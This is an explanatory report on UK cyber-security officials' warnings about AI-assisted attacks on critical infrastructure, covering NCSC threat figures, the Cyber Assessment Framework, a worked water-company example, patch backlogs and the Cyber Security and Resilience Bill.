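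The Straits Times left the probability of an attack out of its headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). ABC News also left it out of its headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), but wrote "likely" in the article.

### The state of the threat in November

In an assessment that accompanied the Annual Review, the NCSC predicted that attackers would mainly use AI to speed up and expand existing techniques (O'Sullivan, 2026, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). It did not expect AI to take over whole attacks. On its web page *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency wrote that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want.

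The year's incidents fit this view. Constantin reported that 88% of those at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote services. AI can help with all four, so the figure doesn't rule out its use, but it does mean that ordinary precautions were still relevant to most attacks.

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 incidents, and rated 80 as nationally significant. Earlier in 2026 Horne had spoken of four nationally significant incidents a week, or about 200 a year. The figure of 80 is not evidence of a surge, and the press reports do not explain why it is lower. The rate may have fallen, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents.

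Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, because AI could find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years. "Real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick, so it has no defined probability.

Officials pointed to the number of flaws that suppliers were fixing. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. But Martin reported that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

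A rise in fixes is partly good news because each one closes a flaw for everyone who installs it. But attackers also learn from fixes, so organisations that cannot keep up with the updates, such as operators of old industrial equipment, may be in more danger than before.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI. ABC News reported that the flaws could, in theory, let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

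Governments and companies hurried to update their systems, and O'Sullivan reported that Edinburgh's council took its website offline. Neither article describes an attack that used the flaws.

When Horne spoke on 3 November, almost two weeks after the release, experts had still not seen a general rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, according to Martin.

The case supports the claim that AI can find serious flaws in important software, but not the claim that it helps attackers exploit them faster. Although a council can take its website offline until it has installed a fix, a water company cannot simply switch off a pump controller while it waits for an engineer.

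## AI for defence and the measures Ellison recommends

In his reported remarks, Ellison says little about AI as a defensive tool. Journalists have quoted him on preparation, suppliers, Cyber Essentials and regulation. He may have discussed defensive AI in posts or talks they didn't quote.

Ellison's colleagues have said more about using AI for defence. In the NCSC's May 2025 press release, Chichester called AI "a powerful opportunity to enhance the UK's resilience". A year later he told security teams that "Attackers aren't omnipotent" and that they should use the technology to their own advantage, according to Expert Insights. The NCSC also wrote a post with AISI on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. NCSC New Zealand's joint guidance, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), adds governance and recovery, and also covers the risks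 of using AI.

### What AI can do for a defender

An AI model can read a program's source code, or probe a running copy, and point out where it might fail. Chichester said in June 2026 that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Someone still has to check that each flaw is real and decide whether it matters. This is harder with operational technology because manufacturers usually don't share the code, and probing an old controller can crash it. To test safely, a water company would need a spare controller.

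Hardening means fixing weaknesses before attackers use them. AI can compare thousands of settings with a secure standard and list the ones to change, but it may flag an unusual connection that a pump's manufacturer uses to read a gauge, so an engineer has to identify which connections the service depends on. Some old controllers can't support strong passwords, and the only option is to restrict who can reach them. Much of this work doesn't need AI. Fixing the default passwords in the Polish attacks required an accurate list of equipment and someone to go through it.

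AI can help detect intrusions by learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. This could help against intruders who use a network's own administration tools, since their programs look legitimate even when their behaviour doesn't. However, false alarms are a problem. A system that examines a million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 gives analysts 100 false alarms a day. Industrial networks are easier to monitor in one respect, because a controller may request the same reading from the same sensor every second, so anything new stands out. But old equipment keeps few records, and an engineer doing maintenance can look much like an attacker.

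AI can also draft, test and install a fix, or disconnect an infected computer within seconds. However, a mistake with a pump controller could stop the water supply, which is what the attacker wanted. It is sensible for AI to recommend disconnecting equipment and for a control-room engineer to approve it, though this is slower. An AI system that can disconnect equipment is also a target for prompt injection.

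### The official advice

techUK reported that the government recommends the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against any others. In *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with an NCSC technical director identified only as Kate, Powell explains that this is because AI often speeds up familiar attacks and makes long-standing weaknesses matter more.

For most companies, this means getting the Cyber Essentials certificate, which Ellison has promoted for years. In its April 2026 letter to business leaders, the UK government also asked them to build the certificate's requirements into their supply chains, and told large organisations to use the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF).

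### How the Cyber Assessment Framework works

The CAF has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting the harm they do. Each breaks down into principles and then into specific outcomes. For each outcome, an assessor compares what the operator does with a list of indicators and judges the outcome achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partly achieved. Regulators can decide which outcomes an operator must reach.

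A checklist might require every computer to have the latest fixes, which a twenty-year-old pump controller could never meet. Under the CAF, the operator can argue that it has controlled the risk another way, such as by isolating the controller and monitoring its only connection. But the result depends on the assessor's judgement, and a lenient assessor could accept a weak substitute.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC updates CNI Cyber Assessment Framework* describes four changes in version 4.0 of the framework, which the NCSC released in August 2025. A new section covers attackers' methods and motives. For instance, an operator that knows some states want to keep hidden access for a future conflict will look for intruders who haven't yet done anything. Another new section covers whether suppliers develop and maintain their software securely. The NCSC also revised the material on monitoring and on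 threat hunting, which means searching for intruders without waiting for an alarm, and expanded the coverage of AI risks throughout.

Nearly all UK bodies with powers to regulate cyber security now use the CAF, according to Computer Weekly. These regulators can give the NCSC's advice some force, as Ofcom, the communications regulator, did in a letter sent on 21 April. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models. Ofcom expected them to take measures in line with the CAF and follow the NCSC's advice on frontier AI, and said it would contact them to check their progress. The letter set no deadline and named no penalty, but an operator that ignored it would have to explain why to Ofcom.

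### Active Cyber Defence

Ellison oversees Active Cyber Defence, a set of free tools for organisations that could not build their own. One of the tools is Early Warning, which the ministers' letter and techUK both recommend. An organisation registers its internet addresses, and the NCSC alerts it if the NCSC's threat information shows signs of an attack or a weakness at one of those addresses.

This fits Ellison and Whitehouse's 2024 hypothesis about showing organisations what outsiders can reach. It also suits a small supplier with one technician, who may not have time to look for problems. But the service can't detect a controller on a private network, and the technician still has to act on the alert.

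### A worked example

A hypothetical water company with 40 pumping stations starts with the CAF's first objective and lists every controller, every connection to it, and every supplier that uses those connections. It finds 12 forgotten remote-access links and removes nine. It adds stronger login checks to the other three and prioritises their fixes because outsiders can reach them. It also registers its internet addresses with Early Warning and stores tested copies of the controllers' programs offline.

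Next it plans for a degraded state, keeping the most important services going without some of its computers. This step shows most clearly why Ellison warns against improvising. At 10 of the stations, the tanks would run dry within four hours, so someone must always be there to work the pumps by hand. With three shifts a day, that takes 30 people. The other 30 stations hold more than a day's water and need one visit a day. If one engineer can visit five stations a day, that takes 6 more people.

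The company therefore needs 36 trained people a day and has 25. It can train office staff, borrow engineers from a neighbouring company, or build bigger tanks. It could also decide now which districts would get lower pressure. Each of these options takes months to arrange or needs a director's approval.

The company also has to plan its recovery. NCSC's *Reducing the risk of highly disruptive cyber attacks* divides recovery into immediate activities, recovery alongside continuing investigation, and rebuilding. The investigation matters because a company that restores its controllers without finding out how the attacker got in may soon lose them again.

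### The patch wave

In the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Whitehouse warned organisations to expect a rush of software updates. He blamed "technical debt", the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people using AI can now exploit this backlog at scale. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that the NCSC expects a "forced correction" across all types of software, from open source to commercial products. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported his warning that companies and governments would have to update their systems quickly.

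Suppose the water company's engineers can install 10 fixes a month on its industrial equipment, and 8 new ones usually arrive. If 30 a month arrive for half a year, the backlog grows by 20 a month to 120. When arrivals return to 8 a month, the engineers can clear only 2 old fixes a month, so the backlog lasts another five years.

AI that finds flaws faster makes this queue longer, but AI that tests fixes may shorten it, though only if testing is what delays the engineers. If the company is limited by how often it can take a pump out of service, it needs spare pumps or more engineers. In the meantime, it can install the most urgent fixes first. If only 3 of the 30 monthly fixes affect equipment that an outsider can reach, the team can install those immediately and still have time for 7 others.

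### Who gains more from AI

Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, thinks AI lowers costs for attackers but is optimistic about defence. He is less worried than many about a shortage of experts. "You don't need that many ninjas. You need layers," he told Computer Weekly, meaning elite units in government and some major companies, backed by good corporate defences.

Horne has said that advanced AI tools can be a "net positive" for cyber security if they are secure from misuse, the BBC's Tidy reports in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*. At the time, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos so that governments, technology companies and banks could secure their systems first. A head start like that helps a bank that can install a fix overnight, but it helps a water company much less if it can't stop the pump to install the fix until after attackers have a similar model.

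Defenders have one lasting advantage because they can study their own systems openly. But the NCSC has warned that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers, Futurescot reported. In response, the NCSC and the science and technology department have a plan called Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to find and respond to threats across the country.

Critics doubt that the plan addresses the main problem. One told SecurityWeek that organisations were mostly breached because they failed at the basics, not because of sophisticated AI attacks. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio said that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence from working at "true machine speed". Both critics work in an industry that sells security products, but the NCSC has given similar warnings about technical debt.

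The two sides may be right about different systems. AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when the target is a modern website, but helps attackers more when it is an old controller. Essential services depend on both, so spending on replacement equipment and manual backups may do more than better AI to determine who has the advantage.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Advice alone won't make a company spend that money. Ellison has called the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen the 2018 regulations, "a critical step".

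Organisations currently have to tell their regulator about an incident only if it has already caused significant disruption, according to a speech in the July 2026 Lords debate carried by Westminster Brief. The Bill would also cover incidents that could do serious harm later, such as ransomware or an intruder keeping access for a future crisis. Organisations would have to notify the regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours.

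Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that data centres and digital and IT service providers would have to notify customers who had probably been harmed by an incident. A hospital could then disconnect from a compromised supplier before the attack spread.

These reports would give the NCSC better evidence about hidden intruders, a threat outsiders currently have to take largely on trust. But the 24-hour reporting period starts only when the organisation becomes aware of a qualifying incident, so the rule would do little if an operator mistook an attack for a contractor's error, as managers at the smaller Polish plant did.

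The government added a proposal on AI late in the Bill's passage. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported an amendment of 19 October 2026 that would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

The Bill has moved slowly. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that they voted 278 to 93 against a change, backed mainly by Conservatives, to one of those amendments. In early December the Bill was still not law, and the Lords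 were due to consider it again on 7 December.

### Criticism from Parliament

*Are we ready?*, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's report of 16 November 2026, said the government "appears complacent" and the UK was underprepared for potentially catastrophic risks. The inquiry covered far more than cyber attacks, including food supplies and the possibility of war, so its verdict is not specifically about AI or the NCSC. The report also complained that plans deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, when several could happen at once or set each other off.

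The committee criticised the Bill directly. Alexander Martin (2026) of The Record reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the committee thought the Bill would set useful minimum requirements but that "its scope is limited". The committee wanted regulation to cover more organisations, and regulators to have the resources to enforce it. The Bill excludes most of the public sector, although a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit told the committee that the sector's resilience was "extremely low". UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists further recommendations, including legal duties for businesses essential to national resilience and regular stress tests across sectors.

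Another gap is the food sector, which the Bill leaves out. A minister wrote to MPs in July to explain why. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by November attackers had tampered with refrigeration systems at European supermarket chains and spoiled food. The article also described a survey by NCC Group in which 47% of MPs said the UK was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. NCC Group sells security services, and its survey measures MPs' opinions, not the state of the country's defences.

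The committee also told the government to "stop being squeamish" about describing threats to the public, an argument for more warnings like Ellison's. The Cabinet Office said it would review the report carefully. It said the report called for action across government and society, and added, "That is exactly what this government is doing." Its statement did not address the criticism that the Bill covers too few organisations.
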